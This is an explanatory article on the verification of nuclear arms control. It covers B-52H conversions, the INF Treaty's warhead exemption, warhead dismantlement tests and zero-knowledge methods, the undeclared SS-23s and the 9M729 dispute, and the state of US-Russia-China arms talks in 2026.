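The Air Force had a practical reason to work on the wiring instead of destroying the wing joints. According to the 1996 U.S. Department of State documents, the B-52H could carry conventional weapons on the same joints as nuclear cruise missiles. Destroying the joints would have been easier to verify, but it would have reduced the conventional load the bomber could carry.

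The United States maintained that its conversions complied with the treaty. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* supports the U.S. position on one point, since it says the owner could develop its own procedure and keep using it while the other side asked questions. But the analysis also says the procedure had to let the other side confirm the result, and Russia said it could not confirm the U.S. conversions.

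The United States and Russia disagreed partly over the word "incapable". If it meant only that a B-52H could not use nuclear weapons at present, the United States had done enough by removing the bomber's switch. Russia wanted assurance that the bomber would stay incapable. Some American comments support Russia's worry. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot now at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, called the conversions "a hedge against future uncertainty" and told Defense News that the necessary wiring was probably still in place.

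Still, the treaty guarded against easy reversal by allowing repeated inspections. If the Air Force had secretly restored a bomber, inspectors might have found it on any later visit to its base. The Covid-19 pandemic interrupted these inspections, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. After that, Russia could not check inside a converted B-52H, partly by its own choice.

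### Has the United States reversed the conversions?

Before New START expired, Congress passed a law, signed in December 2024, that lets the Air Force restore the converted B-52Hs once the treaty is no longer in force. Scappatura and Tanter report that if the Air Force uses this power, the work should start within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. They write in their introduction that Congress mandated the work, but in their detailed account of the law they describe it as optional, as does TWZ.

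In August 2024 the Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to some 30 B-52s would cost about $4.5 million (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). That is about $150,000 per aircraft, less than the $189,000 that Brookings gives for demolishing one Minuteman II silo. Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 programme office, called the work "relatively easy". These are forecasts from the organisation that would do the work, and they may leave out the cost of training more crews for nuclear missions.

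Most of the time needed to restore the bombers would be spent waiting for scheduled maintenance. Knight expected crews to do the work during planned overhauls, which the Air Force usually schedules two years ahead. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, had objected in June 2024 that the work would add expense and could disrupt the B-52's other upgrades. The Air Force's estimate weakens his objection about cost, but the bombers are also due for new engines and radars, which would compete with the restoration for maintenance time.

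In the months after the treaty expired, the Air Force described restoration as an option but did not announce a decision to proceed. Soon after expiry, Air Force Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could make its whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable "if directed by the President". In April 2026 Gebara told Congress that any change to the size of the nuclear force would depend on future assessments and must not compete with the modernisation already under way.

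Restoring the 30 active bombers would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52Hs from 46 to 76, but it would not immediately add many weapons. Each B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the existing 46 can carry 920. Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate that the force has only about 500 of these missiles. The extra bombers would matter more once the Air Force had more missiles. In April, a Pentagon official said the Air Force will buy more of the new missiles than it had planned, according to *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026).

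The position on reopening submarine tubes is less clear. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2026 that more launchers at sea would be "very beneficial", Liang reports. He may have meant reopened tubes, but the Navy is also considering three more of its new Columbia-class submarines. Reopening all 56 tubes would add almost as many launchers as three Ohio-class submarines have now. The gain would be temporary, as the Arms Control Association expects about one Ohio-class submarine a year to reach the end of its planned service life from 2027.

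## Why were the warheads kept, and could their dismantlement be verified?

The United States wanted to keep the uranium and plutonium in its INF warheads, and it did not want Soviet inspectors to learn how the warheads were designed. The treaty therefore let both countries remove the warheads and reuse them. Scientists have since developed several ways to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design, but no arms control treaty has used them to verify a dismantlement. The American purchase of 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium came closest, but its monitors could check only the material and did not watch anyone take a warhead apart.

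### Why the treaty spared the warheads

The exemption, a single sentence in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, let the owner remove the "nuclear warhead device and guidance elements" beforehand. Inspectors therefore watched crews destroy the front section while the explosive part was in storage elsewhere.

The State Department analysis that the White House sent to the Senate gives the official reasons for keeping the warheads. Destroying warheads and guidance systems would have been meaningless unless the treaty also banned making new ones. Such a ban would have been extremely difficult to verify because warheads are so small. The United States also wanted the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction.

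Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and two of the treaty's negotiators said in the Senate that the United States had insisted on preserving the warheads, partly to shield sensitive technology from Soviet inspectors. Frances Farenthold, who watched the first American elimination in Texas, writes in *A Breakthrough in Arms Control?* that the government planned to keep the warheads whole.

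The first official reason depends on the second. The two governments banned producing new INF missiles, and they could have banned producing new warheads for them too if they had known how to verify such a ban.

### What became of the warheads?

The United States rebuilt the Pershing II's warhead, the W85, as an aircraft bomb called the B61-10, according to Brookings' *Pershing II Missile Test Launch*. It made about 200 of these bombs in 1990 and 1991, while crews were still burning the last Pershing IIs. The rebuilt warheads went back to Europe. The B61-10 appears in the inactive stockpile in a later SIPRI list.

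Most of the W84 warheads made for the American cruise missile stayed in storage. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists writes that the United States made about 400 and no longer needed them by the time production ended in 1988. It formally retired them in 2006 and 2007, and about 380 were left when a plant in Texas began dismantling them a few years later. Even then, the government told Kristensen that it would consider reusing the components.

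In October 2018, after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, a former National Security Council official named the W84 as a possible warhead for a new missile in the banned range, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 41*.

Much less is public about the Soviet warheads. The 654 SS-20s that the Soviet Union destroyed could have carried up to 1,962 warheads, although it may not have built a full set for every spare missile. The treaty did not require the Soviet Union to say where the warheads went. Some of their uranium may have ended up in American power stations through the purchase that began in 1993.

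### The objection in the Senate

The best-known critic of the exemption was Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He complained that the treaty did not dismantle "the part of the nuclear weapon that kills people and destroys property", and that the Soviet Union might aim the same warheads at the United States. Time treated this as a conservative's tactic to delay the treaty. Still, the B61-10 shows that a warhead could return to service after its missile was eliminated.

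Helms also suspected the Soviets of hiding missiles. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a 1988 press report, he cited intelligence data suggesting that they could have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 they had declared. Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, replied that the Soviet figures were broadly within the range of American estimates. Helms's two complaints reinforce each other, because a hidden missile is dangerous only with a warhead, and the treaty let the Soviet Union keep many warheads.

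The treaty's defenders argued that a warhead is of little use without something to carry it. Missiles and their launchers are large, so the other side can count them, and they take a long time to replace. Warheads are much harder to count, even now. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) notes that for several years American intelligence estimated that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range warheads. By contrast, Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed exactly 540 deployed long-range launchers.

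This defence is weaker when the owner already has another way to carry the warhead. The United States had many aircraft that could drop a B61, so it only had to build the bomb itself to reuse the old Pershing warheads. The treaty did remove the faster weapon, since a ballistic missile reaches its target much sooner than an aircraft.

### How START counted warheads

START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many an individual missile carried. For existing types, the State Department's *START Treaty* takes the number from a database the two countries agreed on. For a new type, it uses the largest number of reentry vehicles the owner had put on the missile in a flight test. The other side could monitor flight tests, and a military would presumably be reluctant to rely on a load it had never tested.

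Attribution let each side calculate the other's total from the number of missiles, but the total could be very inaccurate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the rules undercounted bomber weapons so heavily that the United States could have deployed up to 9,000 nuclear weapons under a limit of 6,000.

A country could also lower its total by taking warheads off missiles and keeping the missiles, a practice called downloading. The *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* allowed each side to reduce the number of warheads attributed to existing missile types, up to an overall maximum. Under the American plan for START II, the Air Force would have kept 500 Minuteman III missiles and cut each from three warheads to one, removing 1,000 warheads without destroying any missiles.

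New START instead counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, and inspectors could choose a missile and look at its front. The treaty still counted each bomber as one warhead. When the inspections stopped, confidence in the warhead count fell. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it. The department was much more confident that Russia had not gone far over the limit.

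### How quickly could stored warheads go back?

Uploading means putting stored warheads back on missiles or bombers. The table gives estimates from *The Aftermath*, which the Federation of American Scientists published when New START expired in February 2026. The times also draw on work by Kristensen and colleagues.

| Carrier | Possible American increase | Possible Russian increase | Likely time |
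|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads | About 400 warheads | Several years |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500, or 800 to 900 at most | 200 to 300 | Months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds of weapons | Hours to weeks |

The United States has downloaded its land-based missiles, meaning it removed some of their warheads but kept the missiles. All 400 deployed missiles carry one warhead, but about half could carry three, which would bring the total to about 800. Submarines would have to return to port in turn to load more warheads, and filling every submarine missile would leave commanders unable to fire just a few warheads at a time. Bombers could be loaded fastest because many of their weapons are already stored at the bomber bases.

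The Federation of American Scientists thinks a full upload could nearly double both deployed arsenals, though it considers one highly unlikely. Kristensen and colleagues put the possible Russian increase at up to 60%, a figure from 2023. They also estimate that Russia now has about 1,796 long-range warheads deployed and 810 in storage. Loading all 810 would increase the deployed total by 45%, so a larger increase would need new warheads or some from other stocks.

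Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate in February 2026 that the United States should avoid facing "a rapid Russian upload campaign" during China's nuclear build-up, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

### The 1967 test with real and fake weapons

The United States had tried inspecting warhead dismantlement two decades before the INF Treaty. In the 1960s it offered to move 60,000 kg of weapons uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000 kg. Both countries would destroy nuclear weapons to supply the uranium. In 1963 the Pentagon and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up a programme to find out whether such measures were technically feasible (Federation of American Scientists, *Project CLOUD GAP*). Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, expected a test to be "of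 doubtful value" (Atomic Energy Commission, *Project Cloud Gap*, 1967).

The test ran from June to October 1967 at four of the commission's plants. Workers took apart 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes made from training weapons and conventional munitions. American military officers acted as inspectors. Some teams could only look at the weapons and the material that came out of them. Others had more access, and those with the most could study X-rays of the weapons.

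The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports that inspectors with the least access correctly judged whether a weapon was real 49% of the time, while those with the most access were right 81% of the time. Calling every weapon real would have been right for 40 of the 72, or 56%.

But access also exposed classified information. Specialists who followed the inspectors counted 34 pieces exposed at the lowest level of access and 112 at the highest. One team picked up a tiny radioactive sample in a work area that the plant had already cleaned, and analyzing it revealed classified information.

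The inspectors did even worse at checking the uranium and plutonium afterwards. They analysed samples in the plants' own laboratories, where technicians secretly swapped material or altered the equipment in 187 of 504 operations. The inspectors caught seven of these, or 4%, mostly because equipment failed or laboratory staff made mistakes, and a team of professional scientists caught none.

The agency concluded that a cheat could make a sample appear to contain up to 5% more uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium explosive, than it did. That could have hidden a shortfall of nearly three tonnes in the 60 tonnes the United States offered. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory.

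The agency thought a special facility could protect most weapon secrets if inspectors saw very little. But inspectors would need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably sure that the weapons were real. Later methods were attempts to protect the secrets while still giving inspectors that assurance.

### The Helsinki plan for START III

In March 1997, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed at Helsinki to include warheads in the next treaty, START III. Their *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997), published in Public Papers of the Presidents, set out a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads for each country by the end of 2007. It also called for openness about warhead stocks and for "the destruction of strategic nuclear warheads", partly to prevent a rapid increase in warhead numbers (uploading).

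The two presidents had agreed to begin negotiations only once START II was in force, but the treaty never took effect. According to the Acronym Institute, American officials were still working out what to propose while they waited for Russia to ratify it.

Negotiators would also have had to define "warhead." START I used the word for a unit for counting, and its English and Russian terms did not mean quite the same thing. Hadley (1998) compared the two and concluded that a treaty to reduce nuclear explosive devices would need a more specific word than "warhead" or the Russian *boyegolovka*.

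### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a separate effort to deal with the material from warheads. Each country would place surplus material from its weapons under IAEA monitoring indefinitely and would not be able to take it back for weapons. Thomas Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, recommends the effort as a starting point for anyone designing a way to verify dismantlement.

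Verification was difficult because some of the material was still in a secret form, such as a weapon part. The IAEA's normal inspections measure exactly how much material there is and what it consists of, and for a weapon part those figures may be secret. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the nuclear powers to help other countries build weapons. So the IAEA had to reach independent conclusions without learning anything about weapon design. The work concentrated on weapon-grade plutonium, which VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* defines as at least 93% plutonium-239.

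The three parties developed and tested special equipment and made substantial progress in working out how to use it at the first sites. Elections then brought new leaders to power in both countries, and according to Shea, their governments decided to end the effort, "call it a success, and walk away". Other countries had asked in 2000 for the initiative to be completed and put into practice, so the immediate reason it stopped was political.

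### Buying the uranium

The United States also bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. In February 1993, Russia agreed to convert 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into fuel for American power stations over 20 years. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) equates this to about 20,000 warheads, which works out at 25 kg each.

Russian plants mixed the weapons uranium with uranium that contained much less uranium-235. Weapons uranium is typically about 90% uranium-235, while most reactor fuel is below 5%. Mixing is easy, but reversing it takes an enrichment plant and a lot of work.

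By August 1996, Russia had diluted only 13 tonnes. From 2000 it processed 30 tonnes a year, equivalent to about 1,200 warheads, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete*. The programme ended in December 2013 and, over its lifetime, provided about a third of the enrichment services needed for American reactor fuel, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013).

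From 1995 until deliveries were 95% complete, American experts visited the Russian processing plants 359 times. They watched the work, took measurements with their own equipment and read the plants' records. Russian monitors made similar checks in the United States.

These checks were easier than the ones in 1967 because monitors could check the uranium without learning anything about a weapon's shape. Russia was also paid for what it delivered, which gave it a reason to continue. But the monitors measured uranium, and the figure of 20,000 warheads is a conversion from tonnes. It does not show which warheads Russia dismantled or how many it had left.

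### How can inspectors confirm a warhead without learning its design?

One approach is to measure a few attributes, properties that any warhead of a certain kind should have. Inspectors might check whether a sealed container holds plutonium, whether it is weapon-grade, and whether its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. Gamma rays from the container reveal the mix of isotopes, and neutrons help determine the mass. The exact values could be secret, so inspectors learn only whether each one passes its threshold.

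A plain lump of weapon-grade plutonium could pass all three tests. A country that cheated this way would have to give up real plutonium, but could keep the warhead it was supposed to dismantle.

Template comparison is a stricter method, in which inspectors take a warhead they believe is genuine and check whether others give the same readings. American inspectors had done something similar with their neutron readings at SS-25 bases. It is hard to be sure that the template itself is genuine. One solution is to take it from a randomly chosen missile on duty, since a country is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it relies on.

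Both approaches usually need an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurements and shows only a green or red light. Neither side can fully trust it. The warhead's owner worries that the device might leak or store the measurements, and the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged the light to turn green. The two sides can build the device from simple parts that both can examine, or make several and let the inspectors pick some to take apart. But after inspectors have used a device on a real warhead, the owner may not want them to examine the device again.

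### The zero-knowledge method

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography, shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their method, the equipment never records the secret in a form that anyone could steal.

The paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She secretly prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus the number in a cup. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in both and doesn't learn how many were in each cup.

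Suppose Alice is cheating, with 40 marbles in one cup and 50 in the other. She can put 60 in one bucket and 50 in the other, but both totals come to 100 only if Bob pairs the cup of 40 with the bucket of 60. If he pairs them the other way, he finds 90 and 110. She has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round, so her chance of escaping it in all five rounds is one in 32, or about 3%.

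For a warhead, the method works like this:

1. The owner secretly preloads two sets of detectors with bubbles. Each detector contains droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so it needs no electronics.
2. The inspectors choose which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the warhead they are checking.
3. A machine fires neutrons through both objects, which adds more bubbles to each detector.
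4. The inspectors count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector should show about the same agreed total.

If the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles and the template lets through enough neutrons to make 300 in one detector, the owner preloads that detector with 700. A fake that lets through enough to make 400 would bring the count to 1,100. A count of 1,000 typically varies at random by about 32, its square root, so an excess of 100 stands out, especially if the counts in other detectors are off as well.

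The random variation does not reveal anything either. The numbers of preloaded and new bubbles each follow a Poisson distribution, so their total follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1,000, however the owner divided that average between the two.

The method protects the owner's secrets only if the objects match. If they differ, the bubble counts show where and by how much. This discourages cheating, but an honest owner who positions a warhead slightly wrong could also reveal secret information.

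### Experiments since 2014

Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, built a working version in 2016. Using the bubble detectors, they could confirm that two arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes were identical without revealing the pattern.

Fast neutrons reveal shape and density well but are poor at telling one uranium isotope from another, so inspectors using them might miss a cheat who swapped the weapons uranium for ordinary uranium of the same size. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has worked on this problem with gamma rays, which make each isotope emit radiation at its own characteristic energies. The owner hides the true amounts by adding a foil with an undisclosed quantity of the same isotopes, and inspectors compare the combined signal with the template's. In 2018, Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian reported that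 they could tell "genuine" test objects from hoaxes in this way.

Both experiments used stand-ins, and a real warhead is more complicated and gives off its own radiation. After confirming that a warhead is real, inspectors still have to follow it through the dismantling without seeing inside, using seals and guarded rooms, and make sure that the parts coming out match what went in. As with the INF missiles, they can check only the warheads that the owner brings them.

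### Where does this stand in 2026?

Warhead verification is further from use than it was in 1997, because the United States and Russia no longer have any treaty limiting their long-range weapons. In 2020 the Trump administration asked for new verification measures and a freeze on warheads in return for a short extension of New START, and Russia refused. The Federation of American Scientists says that funding cuts at the State Department and at the nonproliferation office of the American nuclear weapons agency have since left the government less able to carry out a new agreement.

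Dismantlement has also slowed, so there is less of it to verify. The United States dismantled an average of more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,020 retired but largely intact warheads waiting for dismantlement.

Most recent proposals have gone back to counting missiles and bombers. One, by a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists and Igor Morić of Princeton, would monitor launchers and bombers with satellites instead of inspectors.

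On 19 November 2026, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China agreed at Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Two days later, Jeffrey Lewis (2026) suggested in *The 700 Club* that each country pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the former New START limit. All three are already below it. By his count, the United States had 659 and Russia 540 in September 2022, and China had about 492 in 2025.

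Lewis chose missiles and bombers partly because satellites can count them, whereas verifying warhead cuts would take inspections beyond any that China has accepted. He acknowledges that a limit on missiles and bombers would not stop China from building more warheads, the same drawback that Helms pointed to in 1988.

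## Did the verified destruction last?

None of the 2,692 missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty returned to service, but the ban on the whole class did not last. The Soviet Union had left 72 missiles out of its declaration, and Russia later developed a cruise missile that the United States said broke the treaty. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 and New START in 2026. Russia and the United States both have ground-launched intermediate-range missiles again.

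### The undeclared SS-23s

The Soviet Union announced in October 1989 that it had destroyed all its SS-23s. American inspectors had watched crews blow up 239 of them at Saryozek. In March 1990, East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s of its own. When the U.S. government asked about them, Soviet officials said they had sent SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990).

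The Soviet Union transferred 72 SS-23 missiles, 24 to each of three countries, about two years before it signed the INF Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). Moscow argued that the transfers did not violate the treaty because they came before the signing and the three countries were not parties. The United States accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith.

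The Soviet legal argument had some force, because the United States had itself kept West Germany's Pershing IAs out of the treaty on the grounds that they belonged to an ally. But everyone knew about the Pershings, and West Germany had publicly promised to scrap them.

American inspectors had worked in two of the three countries without finding the missiles. Richter shows that the treaty data listed six Soviet missile bases in East Germany and one in Czechoslovakia, but inspectors could not visit the East German or Czechoslovak armies' own bases.

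American intelligence had also missed the SS-23s in Eastern Europe. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, pointed out in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that the Pentagon had publicly estimated in 1988 that the whole Soviet inventory held "over 75" SS-23s. Moscow declared 200 at the signing and 239 when the treaty entered into force, and Hyde argued that it must have decided at that point to leave out the missiles in Eastern Europe. He thought the United States would have stayed "totally in the dark" if Eastern Europe's communist governments had not fallen.

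Hyde was a long-standing sceptic about verification, but the figures support the complaint. Including the 72, there had been at least 311 SS-23s, so almost a quarter of them were left out of the declaration.

Germany and the Czech Republic had destroyed their SS-23s by 1997. Bulgaria and Slovakia each still had fewer than ten and resisted American requests to destroy them, citing cost, the environment and national security. By then the United States had secured the destruction of the connecting sections that would have let the missiles carry nuclear warheads. Richter says the European allies on both sides destroyed their own shorter-range missiles between 1991 and 2002, outside the INF verification system.

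### The 9M729 cruise missile

In July 2014 the US State Department accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, but did not name the missile or publish its evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out the fuller account that Daniel Coats, the US intelligence director, gave in November 2018.

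According to Coats, Russia probably began developing the 9M729 missile by the mid-2000s and exploited an exemption in the treaty to test it. The treaty allowed a country to test a cruise missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either flight could have passed as legal, but together they helped Russia develop a long-range missile that it could fire from a truck. Russia finished the tests by 2015 and deployed the missile in December 2016.

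Russia denied all this. It did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published its name in late 2017. Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, then described it as an upgraded missile for the short-range Iskander system and said it had flown less than 480 km in a test at its maximum range. Russia also countered that the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

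Outsiders cannot fully check the American case because the United States has not published its data on the Russian tests. But it gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, and NATO governments publicly urged Russia to return to compliance. Russia's late admission that the missile existed also makes its denial of a violation less convincing.

### Could inspections have settled the dispute?

INF inspections ended in 2001, before Russia is believed to have started work on the 9M729 cruise missile. Inspections might have missed it even if they had continued. Inspectors could visit only listed sites, and the permanent monitors at Votkinsk were looking for vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20, which was far bigger than a cruise missile.

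The United States noticed the problem without inspectors. Press reports say it had identified suspicious activity by 2008, eight years before the deployment. It raised the matter with Russia in 2013 but had no way to make Russia stop, and the treaty's dispute commission made no progress when it met in November 2016 and December 2017.

In January 2019, according to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. In exchange, the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting infrastructure. Russia displayed the missile's canister anyway to journalists and foreign military attachés, but American and NATO officials stayed away. Russia said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older,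 permitted missile only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system.

Examining a canister would have revealed little about the 9M729's range. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 by name, so inspectors could identify one by measuring it, but it banned new missiles by range, which depends on the engine, the fuel and the weight of the warhead. Even after a close inspection of the missile itself, the United States and Russia would still have disagreed about how far it could fly.

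Even a small violation could damage the treaty. James Mattis, then about to become US defence secretary, said in early 2017 that Russia would not gain a "significant military advantage" from its violation, but that leaving it unanswered could undermine other arms control agreements. By October 2018, he was calling the situation "untenable".

### How the treaties ended

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. On 2 February 2019 it gave the required six months' notice, and both countries suspended their obligations. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

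New START expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had already used the one extension it allowed. Putin had offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year while they negotiated a replacement, but Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discuss a press report that American and Russian envoys had informally agreed to respect New START's limits for six months. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, thought such a deal would mean little without agreed definitions or verification. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reports that American officials denied there was a deal.

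Neither country rushed to rebuild, and DeCamp reported in late September that there was still no sign of either side deploying extra warheads or launchers. This evidence is stronger for launchers than for warheads, because satellites cannot count warheads.

### Which missiles have the two countries built since?

Russia has the 9M729 and a newer ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, which it first fired in November 2024 at a missile factory in Ukraine. Lewis and Stein (2024) said in *The Oreshnik IRBM* that this looked like the first use of an intermediate-range ballistic missile in combat, although the target was closer than such a missile's usual range. Russia fired more Oreshniks in a large attack a few weeks before June 2026 (Orlova, 2026, *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns*). The timeline in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* ends with Russia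 placing the Oreshnik in Belarus.

The Oreshnik is related to the RS-26, which Russia had presented as an ICBM and Lewis and Stein describe as "treaty-skirting". Lewis complains that Putin treats the Oreshnik as an ICBM or an intermediate-range missile as it suits him. When missiles are defined by range, this kind of dispute can arise near the 5,500 km boundary.

The United States began research on new ground-launched missiles in December 2017, while the INF Treaty was still in force. The treaty banned flight tests and production but allowed research. In summer 2024, the United States announced "episodic deployments" of long-range weapons in Germany, according to Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025). As of August 2025, the plan was to station two systems there in 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Russia ends nuclear missile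 moratorium, blaming US moves in Europe* (2025). The systems were Typhon, a ground launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile.

The INF Treaty's narrow ban made it easier for the Army to bring back ground-launched Tomahawks with its Typhon system. The BGM-109G missiles that the Air Force sawed in half in Arizona were Tomahawks built for launch from trucks. The treaty did not cover the Navy's version, which stayed in service, so the Army mainly needed a new launcher.

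### Russia's moratorium

After the INF Treaty ended, Russia said it would observe a moratorium on deploying INF-range missiles. In the version Putin first stated in 2019, Russia would not deploy them in any region until American ones arrived there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. In December 2021 Russia proposed a stricter mutual version, under which neither Russia nor the United States would place such missiles abroad, or anywhere on its own territory from which they could reach the other.

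Russia dropped the moratorium on 4 August 2025, citing American progress towards deploying missiles. This changed less than it might seem, because Russia had already used the Oreshnik in combat the previous November and, by the American account, had deployed the 9M729 more than eight years earlier. The moratorium also had no verification measures, so other governments had only Russia's word that it was complying.

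### Arms talks at the end of 2026

The joint statement from the Shenzhen summit of 19 November 2026 promised the dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also gave no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with its decisions, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

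The next day Ryabkov, who had defended the 9M729 in 2018, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China. Kommersant's *Рябков: оснований продолжать диалог по контролю над ядерным оружием пока нет* (2026) reports that he still thought the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. No negotiations had begun by December.

The United States wants China in any new treaty. China has consistently refused because its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia says a wider treaty should include Britain and France. Chinese President Xi Jinping's statement at Shenzhen was a small sign of movement, because it left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

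### What did the destruction achieve?

Russia had no ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in service for about 25 years, from the destruction of the last SS-20 in May 1991 to the deployment of the 9M729 in December 2016. If only ballistic missiles count, the gap lasted 33 years, until Russia first used the Oreshnik. The United States had none for at least 28 years, until the treaty lapsed.

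Missiles of the kind banned by the INF treaty were slow to return. If the American account is right, Russia took about ten years to develop and deploy the 9M729, although it would probably have moved faster if it hadn't had to hide the work. The United States took more than six years to go from initial research to announcing a deployment in Germany. By comparison, a country can load stored warheads onto bombers within hours or weeks.

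The cost of rebuilding is harder to judge. Neither country could restore its old missiles cheaply, the way the Air Force can restore a converted B-52, so each had to pay for new missiles or launchers. But both could draw on missile programmes that the INF Treaty did not cover, which must have saved them much of the cost of starting again.

The destruction explains only part of the gap. Solid-fuel missiles deteriorate, and the SS-23s left in Bulgaria and Slovakia were already ageing by 1997. Most of the SS-20s would probably have worn out before 2016 even if nobody had destroyed them. Destroying them removed the threat at once, but the ban on building replacements kept it from returning. Inspectors checked that ban for only 13 years.

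## What makes a destruction procedure cheap to verify?

A destruction procedure is cheap to verify when it leaves damage that the other side can see easily and the owner can hardly repair. A good procedure makes it cheap to destroy the item and check that the owner did so, but expensive to restore or replace it. The INF procedures came close to this, at least for missiles. New START tried to make checking cheaper still, but its critics thought it gave up too much.

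### What did the INF eliminations cost?

The US Army and Air Force spent $128 million destroying their 846 missiles, according to Krass's *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (1996). The Pershings accounted for 84% of the money, partly because the Army first flew them home from West Germany. That works out to about $267,000 per Pershing and about $46,000 per cruise missile, which crews only had to drain and saw up.

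Replacing the missiles would have cost far more than destroying them. By the end of the 1987 budget year, the United States had spent $2.6 billion on the Pershing II programme and $3.45 billion on the cruise missile, according to *INF Treaty*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. That is roughly $10.5 million for each Pershing II and $7.8 million for each cruise missile the United States then expected to destroy. These totals include development, so a second batch would have been cheaper. But even at a quarter of the price, a new Pershing II would have cost about ten times as much as destroying an old Pershing.

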